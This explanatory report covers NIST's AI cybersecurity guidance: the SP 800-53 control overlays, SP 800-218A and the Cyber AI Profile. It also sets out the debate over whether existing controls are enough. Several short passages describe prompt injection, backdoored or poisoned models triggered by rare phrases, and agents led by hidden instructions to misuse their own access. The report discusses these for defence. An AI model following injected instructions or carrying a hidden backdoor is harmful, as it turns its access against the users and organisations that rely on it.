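# NIST's cybersecurity guidance for AI systems: SP 800-218A, the SP 800-53 overlays and the Cyber AI Profile

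## The federal security catalogue and the three AI documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidelines, including the catalogue of security measures that most federal computer systems have to follow. Since 2024 it has been adapting its cybersecurity guidance to artificial intelligence (AI) in three documents. SP 800-218A covers how developers build AI models. A series of control overlays covers the safeguards around particular kinds of AI system. The Cyber AI Profile covers how an organisation sets its security priorities when it or its attackers use AI. By December 2026 NIST had finished only SP 800-218A.

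Each of the three AI documents supplements an older publication about computer systems or software in general, and uses its structure and most of its vocabulary. SP 800-218A supplements the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), the overlays supplement the catalogue SP 800-53, and the profile supplements the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0). "SP" stands for Special Publication, and the 800 series is NIST's guidance on information security. SP 800-53 is by far the most elaborate of the three older publications.

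### How SP 800-53 works

NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), is a catalogue of controls, which are safeguards or practices that an organisation uses to protect a system. Examples include limiting who may read a file and training staff to recognise fraudulent emails. The catalogue is in its fifth revision, and NIST updates it in numbered releases.

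NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, AU for audit and accountability, PE for physical and environmental protection, and SR for supply chain risk management. Many of the base controls in a family have control enhancements, which are numbered additions that make the base control stronger or more specific. The enhancement's number goes in brackets, so SC-07(10) is the tenth enhancement of the seventh control in the system and communications protection family. An organisation that selects an enhancement must also implement the base control. NIST (2020) explains in the catalogue's second chapter that the numbers reflect the order in which entries joined the catalogue, so a tenth enhancement need not be stronger or more urgent than a second.

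Every entry has the same parts in the same order: a control statement, which sets out what the organisation has to do; a discussion, with explanation and examples; a list of related controls; the enhancements; and references to laws and other guidance. Assessors judge an organisation against the statement, while the discussion helps people understand and apply it. Anyone who adapts a control to a new technology can therefore change the duty itself by rewriting the statement, or make the much smaller change of adding advice to the discussion.

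AU-02, event logging, makes a good specimen. (Older texts write AU-2; NIST added the leading zeros in November 2023.) Open Security Architecture's *AU-02 Event Logging* and STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, two online copies of the catalogue, give a statement in five parts. The organisation has to:

- (a) identify the types of event that the system is able to log;
- (b) coordinate its logging with the other parts of the organisation that need the information;
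- (c) specify which of those types the system will log, and how often or in what situation;
- (d) explain why the chosen types are adequate for investigating an incident afterwards;
- (e) review and update the choice.

The statement leaves the organisation to specify the events, such as failed logins or deleted files. Part (a) has a bracket for "organization-defined event types", and part (c) has another. NIST calls these blanks organisation-defined parameters. Each is either an assignment, which leaves the value entirely to the organisation, or a selection, which offers a list to choose from. Once filled in, the value becomes part of the control, and assessors hold the organisation to the completed text. The organisation may use one control several times with different values, such as one set of events for its payroll and another for its chatbot.

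The blanks let a text from 2020 apply to systems that its writers did not have in mind. An agency with a chatbot can list users' prompts, the model's replies and the model's calls to outside tools as event types under AU-02, which gives it a logging rule for AI without new federal guidance. But the control statement does not require this. An agency can also fill in the blank with only logins and password changes, although it must then defend that choice under part (d), and a competent assessor might not accept the defence. NIST has included AU-02 in its proposed list of controls for the first AI overlay.

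The catalogue uses AU-04 to illustrate what an enhancement adds. Under AU-04, an organisation sets aside enough storage for the audit records it has decided to keep. Under AU-04(1), it also moves those records to a different system at an interval it chooses. The stated purpose is to preserve the records' confidentiality and integrity. An intruder who takes over the first system can then no longer secretly edit the full record of what they did there.

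An organisation can use one security control to protect several systems. If one team guards a building that houses ten systems, for example, all ten are protected. NIST calls this a common control, which the systems inherit. Other controls belong to a single system, and hybrid controls are partly inherited and partly specific to one system. Inheritance is important for AI because a model usually runs on servers, networks and user accounts that an organisation already protects. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a web page about the overlays, starts from the premise that an AI system's security is closely tied to that of its underlying infrastructure, where many organisations already apply SP 800-53.

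The current edition is Release 5.2.0, which NIST issued on 27 August 2025. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, counts 1,014 controls and enhancements in its *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, excluding entries that NIST has withdrawn. Four of the 20 families hold nearly half of them: system and communications protection (139), access control (131), system and services acquisition (108), and system and information integrity (102). Planning has 11. The release was a minor update in which NIST added three entries, revised one existing entry and changed the discussion of several others.

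### Impact levels, baselines and overlays

Nobody is expected to implement all 1,014. A federal agency first uses a standard called FIPS 199 (a Federal Information Processing Standard) to work out how much harm a failure of the system could do. It rates the likely harm as low, moderate or high for each of three kinds of failure: loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read the information), loss of integrity (someone alters or destroys it) and loss of availability (the people who need it can't get at it). The ratings correspond roughly to limited, serious, and severe or catastrophic harm.

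The highest of the three ratings then sets the level of the whole system. maxwellcti's *NIST SP 800-53B*, a set of study notes, calls this rule by its usual name, the "high water mark". For example, a chatbot that gives the public information about benefits may hold nothing secret and so rate low for confidentiality. If people could lose their income because someone tampered with its answers, the agency might still rate it high for integrity, which would make the whole system high-impact.

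A system's impact level determines its security baseline, a preselected set of controls. The companion volume SP 800-53B, by Ross and Pillitteri, sets out one baseline for each impact level and a separate privacy baseline that applies at every level. Two outside counts, cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* and heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022), give the same totals for the three security baselines, including enhancements. The figure for the privacy baseline comes only from cyber.trackr.live.

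| Baseline | Controls and enhancements | Share of the 1,014 in Release 5.2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | 149 | 15% |
| Moderate impact | 287 | 28% |
| High impact | 370 | 36% |
| Privacy | 96 | 9% |

The counts are not NIST's own, but the 2022 figures are still current because the latest release, 5.2.0, did not change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. AU-02 is in all four baselines. The requirements increase steeply from the low baseline to the high one. Of the 131 entries in the access control family, for example, the low baseline includes 11, the moderate baseline 39 and the high baseline 46.

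So even a high-impact system starts with little more than a third of the catalogue. Organisations can add other controls when a system has needs that the baseline does not meet. In a NIST announcement, Ron Ross, who co-wrote the baselines, compared choosing controls to building a car from parts to suit the driving conditions. NIST calls fitting the controls to a system "tailoring". An organisation tailors a control by changing its text, filling in its parameters or adding explanation, and it tailors a baseline by adding or removing controls.

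An overlay is tailoring done in advance for a whole class of systems. The class may be a technology, a mission or an environment, such as a kind of AI system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the notice that launched the AI series, defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplemental guidance that come from applying the tailoring rules to a baseline. For AU-02, an overlay for chatbots could fill the blank in part (a) with prompts and tool calls. It could instead mention prompts in the discussion as something to consider, or rewrite the statement to require every organisation to log them. These options would bind an organisation to very different degrees, so readers can learn little from the label alone about how demanding an overlay is.

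The overlay also builds on what the organisation has already done. In its AI overlays, NIST assumes a moderate-impact system with its baseline controls already in place. NIST (2026) marks this assumption for review in its outline of the first overlay.

### The two frameworks

The SSDF, published as SP 800-218, is a list of practices for software developers, with each practice broken down into tasks. The practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing software with few weaknesses, and responding to weaknesses found after release. The framework leaves the choice of tools and programming languages to the developer. It focuses on the development process, on the reasoning that a developer who controls access to the code, reviews it and tests it will ship fewer security flaws. SP 800-218A is a Community Profile, which is a version of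 a framework with priorities and notes for one sector or technology. NIST can use these profiles to extend the SSDF to particular kinds of software.

CSF 2.0, which NIST published in 2024, is voluntary guidance for organisations of any kind. It is more general than either of the others. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, a legal briefing, describes it as a set of high-level cybersecurity outcomes, meaning results that an organisation should achieve. They fall under six functions. Govern covers strategy and responsibility, Identify covers knowing one's assets and risks, and Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover cover the stages of an attack from prevention to repair. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are the individual outcomes. The Cyber AI Profile keeps this structure and, as Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework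 For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* explains, adds considerations and a proposed priority for AI to each subcategory.

CSF 2.0, SP 800-53 and the SSDF treat logging differently. CSF 2.0, an outcome framework, calls for log records that the people monitoring the system can use, but does not specify how to achieve this. SP 800-53, a catalogue, divides logging into separate controls, such as AU-02 for choosing which events to log and AU-04 for log storage, each with a statement that an assessor can test. The SSDF, a development framework, has developers set up their tools to record evidence of secure practice while they make the software. A bank that buys a model from an AI company and adapts it could use all three without much duplication. Its board might plan with CSF 2.0, its security staff might pick controls from SP 800-53, and its purchasing department might ask the AI company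 which SSDF tasks it carries out.

The difference in kind also limits what one can conclude from any of the AI documents. An organisation can meet an outcome in the profile with weak or strong measures. A developer can carry out every task in SP 800-218A and still hand the model to a customer who protects it badly. The controls are the most specific of the three, but even they contain blanks for the organisation to fill in.

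### What there is to protect in an AI system

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training rather than from instructions written by a programmer. The training data are the examples it learns from, such as text, images, sensor readings and records of past decisions. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of data, usually to fit it to a task. It changes the model's behaviour by altering the weights or adding to them. An organisation that buys a model and fine-tunes it is therefore a user and, to some extent, a developer, so it is less obvious which guidance it should read.

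NIST's project page for the SP 800-53 AI overlays lists training and test data, model weights and configuration settings as components of an AI system. At first sight these are familiar to a security officer, because they are files on disks that people and programs have permission to read or change. The SP 800-53 catalogue has long had controls for files. People disagree about whether a file of weights needs anything more than other valuable files do.

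NIST also sorts AI systems by what they do. Predictive AI analyses past data to forecast or classify, as when a program screens job applications or assesses borrowers. Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user's prompt; the best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. An AI agent plans and takes actions through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, with limited human supervision. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together. These distinctions matter for security because a predictive model's error gives someone a bad score, while an agent may act on its error, for example by sending an email, before anyone notices.

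### The three AI documents

| Document | Number | Date | Status in December 2026 | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* | SP 800-218A | 26 July 2024 | Final | Producers of AI models, producers of systems that use those models, and buyers of those systems |
| *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS) | IR 8605 and IR 8605A to D, planned | Concept paper August 2025; outline of the first overlay January 2026 | In preparation; no full draft on the project page | Organisations that use predictive, generative or agentic AI, and AI developers |
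| *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Cyber AI Profile) | IR 8596 | 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft; comment period over | Organisations that use AI, defend themselves with it or face attackers who use it |

The "dual-use foundation models" in the first title are large general-purpose models that could also be used to cause serious harm. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) lists the three groups of users in the table and is a profile meant to be read together with SP 800-218.

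The last row is broad because the draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. It is therefore relevant even to a firm with no AI of its own. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and in mid-November NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

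NIST plans to publish the SP 800-53 overlays for AI as separate interagency reports (IR), not as chapters of SP 800-53. IR 8605 is to contain the overview and method, 8605A the overlay for predictive AI, 8605B the one for generative AI, 8605C the one for developers, and 8605D the one for single and multiple agents. The overlays adapt controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue without changing the catalogue itself. The profile, IR 8596, is also an interagency report, so SP 800-218A is the only one of the three documents with an 800-series number.

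Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes another NIST 800-series draft on AI, SP 800-239, which deals with the security of AI data centres. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026. The draft covers the buildings and machines where models are trained and run, and is separate from the overlays and the profile.

### From "AI" to "SI"

On 29 September 2026, four days after those comments closed, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The full text, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not change the wording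 of statutes or require agencies to alter regulations, contracts or other documents that they have already issued.

The order renames artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" but keeps the existing statutory definition. The term therefore covers even a program that sorts job applications, although in the research literature superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. This definition may change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that the president's science adviser had 60 days, which ran out at the end of November, to propose legislative language for a new definition and to assess whether it should modify or replace the statutory definition of AI.

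On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The use cases on the project's page now have titles such as "Using SI Agent Systems". The project behind the Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST's centre for AI standards, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI. Published documents kept their titles and text, so SP 800-218A, the concept paper, the outline and the draft IR 8596 still use "AI". NIST announced the volumes of IR 8605 with "AI" in their titles, but the order applies to new reports, so they will presumably appear with "SI" instead.

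The new abbreviation can confuse readers of the catalogue because SP 800-53 already used SI for its system and information integrity family. SI-04, for example, is the control for system monitoring, and it applies to mail servers as well as language models.

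## Three views on whether existing controls can secure AI

NIST wrote all three AI documents as supplements to older guidance. This approach makes sense only if the measures that protect ordinary software also provide most of the protection AI needs, and NIST thinks they do. Some people who commented on its drafts think that AI breaks assumptions behind the older guidance and therefore needs more than the usual controls. Others are more concerned with who chooses controls from the catalogue than with what it contains. They want the developers of the most capable models to meet fixed levels of protection, based on the attackers those developers have to keep out.

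Much of the public evidence comes from the consultation on the Cyber AI Profile. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft and summarised them in papers for three public working sessions in spring 2026, beginning with NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 28 April. The two papers for the May sessions have the same title. NIST does not name the commenters or give the number on each side, so readers can learn the arguments from the papers but not how many commenters supported each one.

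### The case for building on SP 800-53

NIST starts its argument with the infrastructure that a model shares with other software. A thief can try to steal the model's weights through a stolen password or an unpatched server, as with any other valuable file. On its use-case page, NIST describes the SP 800-53 controls as a common technical foundation for managing AI risks "using methods similar to those required for any type of software".

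Another argument for building on SP 800-53 is that many organisations already employ people who plan, implement and assess its controls. In *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, the slides for a NIST briefing, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) add that assessors could keep using their existing guide, SP 800-53A. A separate AI catalogue would start without experienced staff or an established assessment guide, and organisations would have to apply two sets of rules to the same server.

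The slides include a worked example, model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model so that it gives wrong answers or contains a hidden backdoor. Pillitteri and Vassilev list 11 existing controls and enhancements that might help. Least privilege (AC-06) limits who can alter the model, and change control (CM-03) requires approval and a record of each change. Integrity checks (SI-07(01)) can detect later changes to the file, and supply chain controls (SR-03) apply when the model comes from outside. The organisation then compares the list with what it already does and looks for AI risks that its existing controls do not address. NIST therefore does not claim that the usual controls cover everything.

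However, an integrity check only compares a file with an approved copy. If someone poisoned the model during training, before anyone approved it, the two copies match and the check passes.

NIST has had support for its approach from the start. When it launched the overlay project in August 2025, NIST said feedback from a workshop had led it to base the work on existing resources and frameworks. In its paper for the April session, NIST reports that participants felt strongly and consistently that the profile should build on what exists and not create something new for AI. NIST also gives an example where AI changes nothing important, saying that encrypting model weights is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

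One commenter who published his letter, the management consultant Rasmussen, would go further in this direction. In *Feedback*, Rasmussen (2026) counted 151 uses of the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" across the draft profile's 428 entries, or about one for every three. NIST uses the phrase where it has found nothing specific to AI to add. Rasmussen thinks the real content comes to about 27 objectives, a figure he presents as one person's opinion, and that companies could fit these into the control frameworks they already have. For example, he would put the logging of AI agents' actions under the existing outcome on log records. His main concern is that companies have to keep their lists of controls short and are more likely to adopt a short document.

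### The case that AI breaks the catalogue's assumptions

Critics of this approach can accept everything above about servers and passwords, because their argument is about the model itself. The model differs from ordinary software in three ways that matter for security.

In an ordinary program, the code is a set of instructions that work on data, and much of computer security consists of stopping data from running as code. A language model receives text for both its operator's instructions and the document it has to summarise, so a sentence in the document can act as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness.

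The model's behaviour is also learned, and it comes from the combined effect of a huge number of weights. A reviewer therefore can't find a backdoor by reading the weights, as they could find a line of code that lets anyone log in without a password. Testers can try the model on many inputs, but a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase may never show up.

Flaws are also harder to repair in AI models than in ordinary software. A software company can usually rewrite the faulty code and release an update. An AI developer can retrain the model or put a filter in front of it, but may have trouble showing that the flaw is gone rather than just harder to trigger. Controls such as RA-05 (vulnerability monitoring and scanning) work best when a flaw is a known fault in a known version of a program.

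OpenPolicy (2024) made the bluntest version of this criticism early, in its comments on the draft of SP 800-218A. It argued that traditional methods of monitoring, detection and response are often too slow and manual, and that they are "blind" to AI attack techniques because they were not designed for these kinds of model. OpenPolicy connects technology firms with policymakers, and the firms it works with include start-ups that sell AI security products, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its letter gives no measurements to support the word "blind". Its proposed changes are also milder than its language. Many of them add words such as "continuously update", or a reference to automated tools, to existing SSDF tasks.

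Some unnamed commenters on the profile similarly told NIST that large language models have weaknesses that "exceed standard controls", listing prompt attacks, theft or extraction of weights, and risks from training data. Another comment was that the phrase about standard practices can obscure what is different about AI. It suggested agreeing on specific minimum standards, such as for the privileges agents may have and the tests a system must pass before returning to service after an incident.

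The best statements of the critics' premises are in NIST's own publications. In the introduction to SP 800-218A, NIST says that AI inherits much of the same risk as any other digital system, but calls the blurring of the boundary between code and data a "unique challenge". It accepts that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, so malicious code could run undetected, and it describes AI development as more of an art than an exact science. In the draft profile, Megas and colleagues add that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to identify and diagnose than those of other systems, and that some are difficult to mitigate because they are inherent to the model or its training data. Waters (2025), in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems*, quotes the overlay concept paper's description of AI risks as "distinct from traditional software". These views don't come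 from rival factions within NIST, since Vassilev, who presented the slides on the overlays, also co-authored SP 800-218A.

In its January 2026 outline of the first overlay, NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps and invited them to propose controls or enhancements that are not in SP 800-53. This shows that NIST considers gaps possible, although it did not name any.

NIST and its critics largely agree that AI has new weaknesses, but they disagree about whether a new weakness calls for a new control. The catalogue's controls are written as general duties. SI-10, for example, requires organisations to validate the information that goes into a system. A prompt is such information, so on this reading the catalogue already covers malicious prompts. But SI-10 does not provide a method for telling a malicious prompt from a harmless one, and an organisation without a reliable method cannot fully carry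 out this duty. A new control called "prevent prompt injection" would not provide that method either. The critics are therefore right that the existing controls are not enough where a technique is missing, but adding more controls would not fix this, as NIST argues.

In its paper for the April session, NIST considered giving readers a more explicit answer by rating the change AI makes to each outcome in the profile as minimal, significant or substantial. It preferred to have no scale. It also proposed replacing "standard cybersecurity practices apply" with a statement that it had identified no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity programme. NIST's preferred definition of the new phrase still states that the organisation's existing activities are sufficient for AI systems, within the limits of acceptable risk. The phrase alone sounds more modest, because failing to find a difference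 does not show that there is none.

### The case for fixed protection levels

People who favour fixed levels want each level defined by the attacker it must resist, as in the security levels proposed by the research organisation RAND. A criminal looking for quick money will often give up on a reasonably well-defended company and try another. A foreign intelligence service that wants one particular model may spend years trying to get it, bribe an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. Measures that stop the criminal may do little against the intelligence service, so a developer's claim that it "protects its weights" means little unless the developer also specifies from whom.

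The argument for making such levels compulsory is about incentives. If someone steals the weights of a model that can help carry out serious attacks, the developer can't recall the copy, and much of the harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer. A company that weighs the cost of security against its own expected losses will therefore tend to spend too little, even if it estimates both honestly.

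SP 800-218A lets each company decide which practices to adopt and how much to spend on each. NIST describes the document as a starting point, "not a checklist", and tells organisations to consider risk, cost, feasibility and applicability when they decide. This flexibility suits a document whose readers range from AI laboratories to firms that buy a chatbot. But it also means that the few developers whose models a foreign government might want to steal both pay for the protection and decide how much is enough.

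NIST also uses fixed levels, since its baselines are fixed packages of controls. But a system's baseline depends on how much harm a failure could do, not on who might attack it. Two high-impact systems start with the same baseline even if a foreign intelligence service is interested in only one of them. An agency can add controls to that one, but this too is optional.

The main objections to fixed levels are that someone has to decide which models they apply to, and that attackers improve, so a level that was adequate when a regulator wrote it may be too low two years later. NIST has made a related argument about its own preliminary profile, which gave each outcome a priority from 1 to 3. It now prefers to drop these ratings, partly because priorities differ between sectors and partly because AI changes so fast that the ratings could date the document. The profile's stability over time was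 also a theme at the January 2026 workshop, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026). Differences between sectors are a persuasive reason to drop ratings from guidance that hospitals, shops and power companies all have to use, but a weaker objection to a rule that would cover a few developers with similar assets and similar attackers. The speed of change is a problem for both, although a regulator could revise the levels on a schedule.

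### Where the views part

The three views are largely compatible. A developer that has to resist an intelligence service still needs access control, logging and well-trained staff, and SP 800-53 is a sensible source of controls for all three. NIST could write a fixed security level as an overlay, with every blank filled in. It could also add new controls to the catalogue, as it did on a small scale in August 2025. Only a separate catalogue for AI would conflict with NIST's approach. NIST's summaries record requests for a separate section on agents, but that would be a much smaller step. The remaining disagreements are about model weights, training data, agents and whether voluntary guidance changes what companies do.

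NIST's comparison of model weights with other stored data holds for a file on a disk. But a model has to run to be useful, and while it runs, its weights are in a computer's working memory and customers are sending it queries. The commenters who worry about extraction are concerned about this situation as well as ordinary theft. Supporters of fixed levels would ask which attackers the encryption and the protections around it can keep out.

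On training data, NIST and its commenters almost reverse their usual positions. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 12 May reports that commenters want to extend familiar methods, with organisations recording, signing and monitoring the origin, licensing and quality of training data with the same rigour they apply to code. In the same paper, NIST writes that AI assets have a development and provenance lifecycle that conventional methods do not capture. SP 800-218A gives part of the reason: developers can track versions of source code well, but the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to trace everything that went into them. NIST advises developers to extend secure practices as far as they can and to document what remains uncovered.

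NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the session on 5 May records requests for a separate section on agent security in the Cyber AI Profile. NIST prefers to add examples about agents to selected outcomes. It argues that a separate section would be harder to apply and that the profile should single out a type of AI only when doing so is useful, though it does prefer a separate section for the AI supply chain. Many of the measures it suggests for agents are already used to manage human users: a unique identity, the minimum necessary access, short-lived credentials and a log of actions. Whether these are enough depends on how closely an agent resembles an employee with an account. An attacker who can make the agent follow hidden instructions does not need to steal its password, because the agent will use its own permitted access on the attacker's behalf. NIST has left the matter open and asked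 participants which risks agents bring beyond those of AI systems in general.

The last disagreement is over whether companies will adopt the controls, which better controls would not settle. Private companies are free to ignore SP 800-218A and the profile. OpenPolicy told NIST that setting out controls is inadequate without a way to guarantee and measure their adoption. Supporters of fixed levels would agree, though they would turn to rules before automated tools. But the law firm Crowell & Moring suggests in a briefing that the profile, though voluntary, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs when they judge whether a company took enough care. That prediction concerns a draft, and NIST now proposes to remove the draft's rankings of outcomes, which would make it harder to hold a company to the profile.

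## The secure development profile for AI models (SP 800-218A)

SP 800-218A is the only one of the three AI documents that NIST has finished, so it best shows how well an existing framework can be adapted to AI. It originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required NIST to write "a companion resource" to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST collected suggestions from AI developers, researchers and software security specialists at a workshop in January 2024, issued a draft on 29 April, took comments until 2 June and published the final version on 26 July.

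### Readers and scope

NIST wrote the profile for model producers, which develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models; system producers, which build software that uses such a model; and acquirers, which buy a product or service that contains an AI system. NIST hopes all three will use the same vocabulary with each other. A hospital buying a note-taking assistant could ask the supplier how it carries out task PW.8.2, which covers testing, and the supplier could ask the company that trained the model the same question.

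When several organisations share the work, NIST suggests an agreement specifying who is responsible for each practice and task. The profile does not sort its tasks by audience, so the organisations have to divide them up themselves, and they can easily make mistakes. For example, the hospital may assume that the supplier tested the model, while the supplier assumes that the model's producer did.

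The profile covers developing a model, which includes finding the data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model, and building it into other software. NIST leaves out deployment and operation, as in the SSDF. It also leaves out most data governance and all risks outside cybersecurity, such as privacy, intellectual property and bias. NIST does not distinguish between source code written by people and by AI, because it assumes developers should check all code for weaknesses before using it.

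SP 800-218A doesn't cover operation, which leaves a bigger gap for AI than it would for most software. Many attacks on a language model come in the text people send it once it is in use, and developers can't check that text in advance. The SP 800-53 overlays and the Cyber AI Profile cover systems in use, but both are still unfinished.

NIST does not keep strictly to this boundary. Under task RV.1.1, for example, it recommends logging, monitoring and analysing all inputs and outputs of AI models to detect security problems. A company can do this if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, because it then never sees what most users type.

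### How an entry works

The core of the profile is a 12-page table with the same four groups of practices as the SSDF: Prepare the Organization (PO), Protect Software (PS), Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) and Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV). A code such as PO.5.1 refers to the first task of the fifth practice in the PO group. Each entry gives the task's text, a priority, the additions for AI and a list of references.

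The text of PO.5.1, which NIST took unchanged from the SSDF, tells developers to separate and protect each environment involved in software development. An environment is a set of machines and accounts for one purpose, such as writing code, training a model or testing it. NIST rates the task as high priority and adds seven items for AI:

- C1: consider separating the environments in which programs run, as far as this is feasible;
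- R1: monitor and limit how heavily people use the model during development;
- R2: keep sensitive data used in developing a model only in approved environments;
- R3: give people and programs no more access to training pipelines and model registries than they need;
- R4: continuously monitor training activity and any changes to models in the registry;
- R5: follow recommended practices for configuring each environment securely;
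- R6: continuously look for passwords and other secrets stored as plain text.

(A training pipeline is the series of programs that turns data into a trained model. A model registry is the store where a company keeps its models and their versions.)

R marks a recommendation, something the organisation should do, and C marks a consideration, something it should consider doing. N marks a note with further information. The task number and item number form a unique label, such as PO.5.1.R3, so a buyer can refer to a single item in a contract.

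For task PO.5.1, SP 800-218A cites a list by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, of the ten main types of vulnerability in language-model applications. For other tasks, it also cites NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

Much of this entry would also apply to software that doesn't use AI, such as a payroll program. Only R1 to R4 mention models or training, and they apply familiar rules on access, storage and monitoring to AI development.

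### Priorities and new tasks

The table has 20 practices and 48 tasks. For ten of the tasks, NIST adds nothing about AI and refers the reader to the SSDF. For the other 38, it adds 59 recommendations, 16 considerations and 11 notes.

| Group | Practices | Tasks | High priority | Medium priority | Low priority | Tasks without AI additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PO | 5 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
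| PS | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PW | 9 | 19 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| RV | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 48 | 21 | 22 | 5 | 10 |

The SSDF doesn't assign priorities to tasks, so these ratings are new in SP 800-218A. NIST describes high-priority tasks as critically important compared to the others and medium-priority tasks as directly supporting the security of AI development. Low-priority tasks are useful but generally no more important than most others. Since 43 of the 48 tasks are high or medium, the ratings do little to help a small company decide where to start. They also don't show how much AI changes a task. For example, PW.2.1, a design review by someone who did not work on the design, is high priority, but the profile adds nothing specific to AI for it.

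SP 800-218A adds six tasks to SSDF 1.1. PO.5.3 covers monitoring development environments, PS.1.2 protecting training data, and PS.1.3 protecting model weights. The other three, PW.3.1 to PW.3.3, belong to a new practice, PW.3, on checking the integrity of data before using it for training. NIST also reworded three existing tasks and two existing practices.

Of the profile's 48 tasks, 42 come from the SSDF. This fits NIST's view that most AI security is ordinary security, but it is weak evidence for that view, because NIST started from the SSDF's list and would have kept most of it anyway. NIST's decision to add six tasks is more informative. Four of them are about data, and a fifth is about weights. NIST gave weights their own task even though it also treats them as code, telling developers under PS.1.1 to include them in their secure code storage.

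### Monitoring development environments

In PO.5.3, NIST asks developers to continuously monitor how software behaves in their development environments for suspicious activity. For AI, this covers every component that hosts a model or related resources, such as its weights, configuration, training data or APIs. The monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold or otherwise deserves investigation.

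Someone who tampers with the training data or a saved copy of the model can change its behaviour without touching the source code, so a code review would miss the attack. The new monitoring task gives the developer a chance to catch the attacker.

NIST leaves the threshold to the developer, who may find it hard to set. During training, programs read huge amounts of data and constantly rewrite the weights. If an intruder copies or alters a few files, the developer can have difficulty distinguishing this from normal activity, at least until they have a good record of normal training activity.

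### Inputs and outputs

For PW.5.1, the SSDF's task on secure coding, NIST adds that developers should log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, including prompts, and clean up or drop any that have problems. They should also encode inputs and outputs to prevent unauthorised code from running.

When a web page displays a chatbot's reply that contains program code, the visitor's browser may run the code unless the page encodes the reply so that the browser shows the code as text. This standard defence carries over well to AI because a chatbot is another untrusted source of text.

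Encoding works against malicious code because browsers recognise code by particular characters, which a developer can replace with harmless equivalents. A malicious instruction in plain English contains no such characters, so encoding does not stop a language model from following it. The developer still has to validate the prompt "within the context of the AI model", but NIST does not explain how. SI-10, the SP 800-53 control on input validation, does not explain this either.

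Logging everything also creates a privacy risk, because the logs become a new store of whatever users typed, which may include medical or financial details. NIST does not discuss this trade-off in PW.5.1.

### Scanning and testing models

Under PW.7.2, a high-priority task, NIST recommends scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors. This is an odd place for the recommendation, because PW.7 covers reviewing human-readable code, which includes the programs that load or train a model but not its weights.

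NIST accepts that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, but it gives no method for finding a backdoor in the weights and does not explain what a clean scan would prove. A developer who runs a malware scanner over the model file has arguably followed part of the recommendation, even though the scanner may check only for known malicious programs and not examine what the model learned. A buyer told that a supplier "carries out PW.7.2" should ask what the supplier scanned and what it scanned for.

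SP 800-218A lists several kinds of test that developers can use for PW.8.1, including penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and red teaming, in which they play the part of an attacker more broadly. Under PW.8.2, it recommends testing all models for vulnerabilities and retesting them whenever developers retrain them or add new data sources. Under RV.1.2, it recommends frequent, mostly automated scans and tests afterwards, along with periodic audits.

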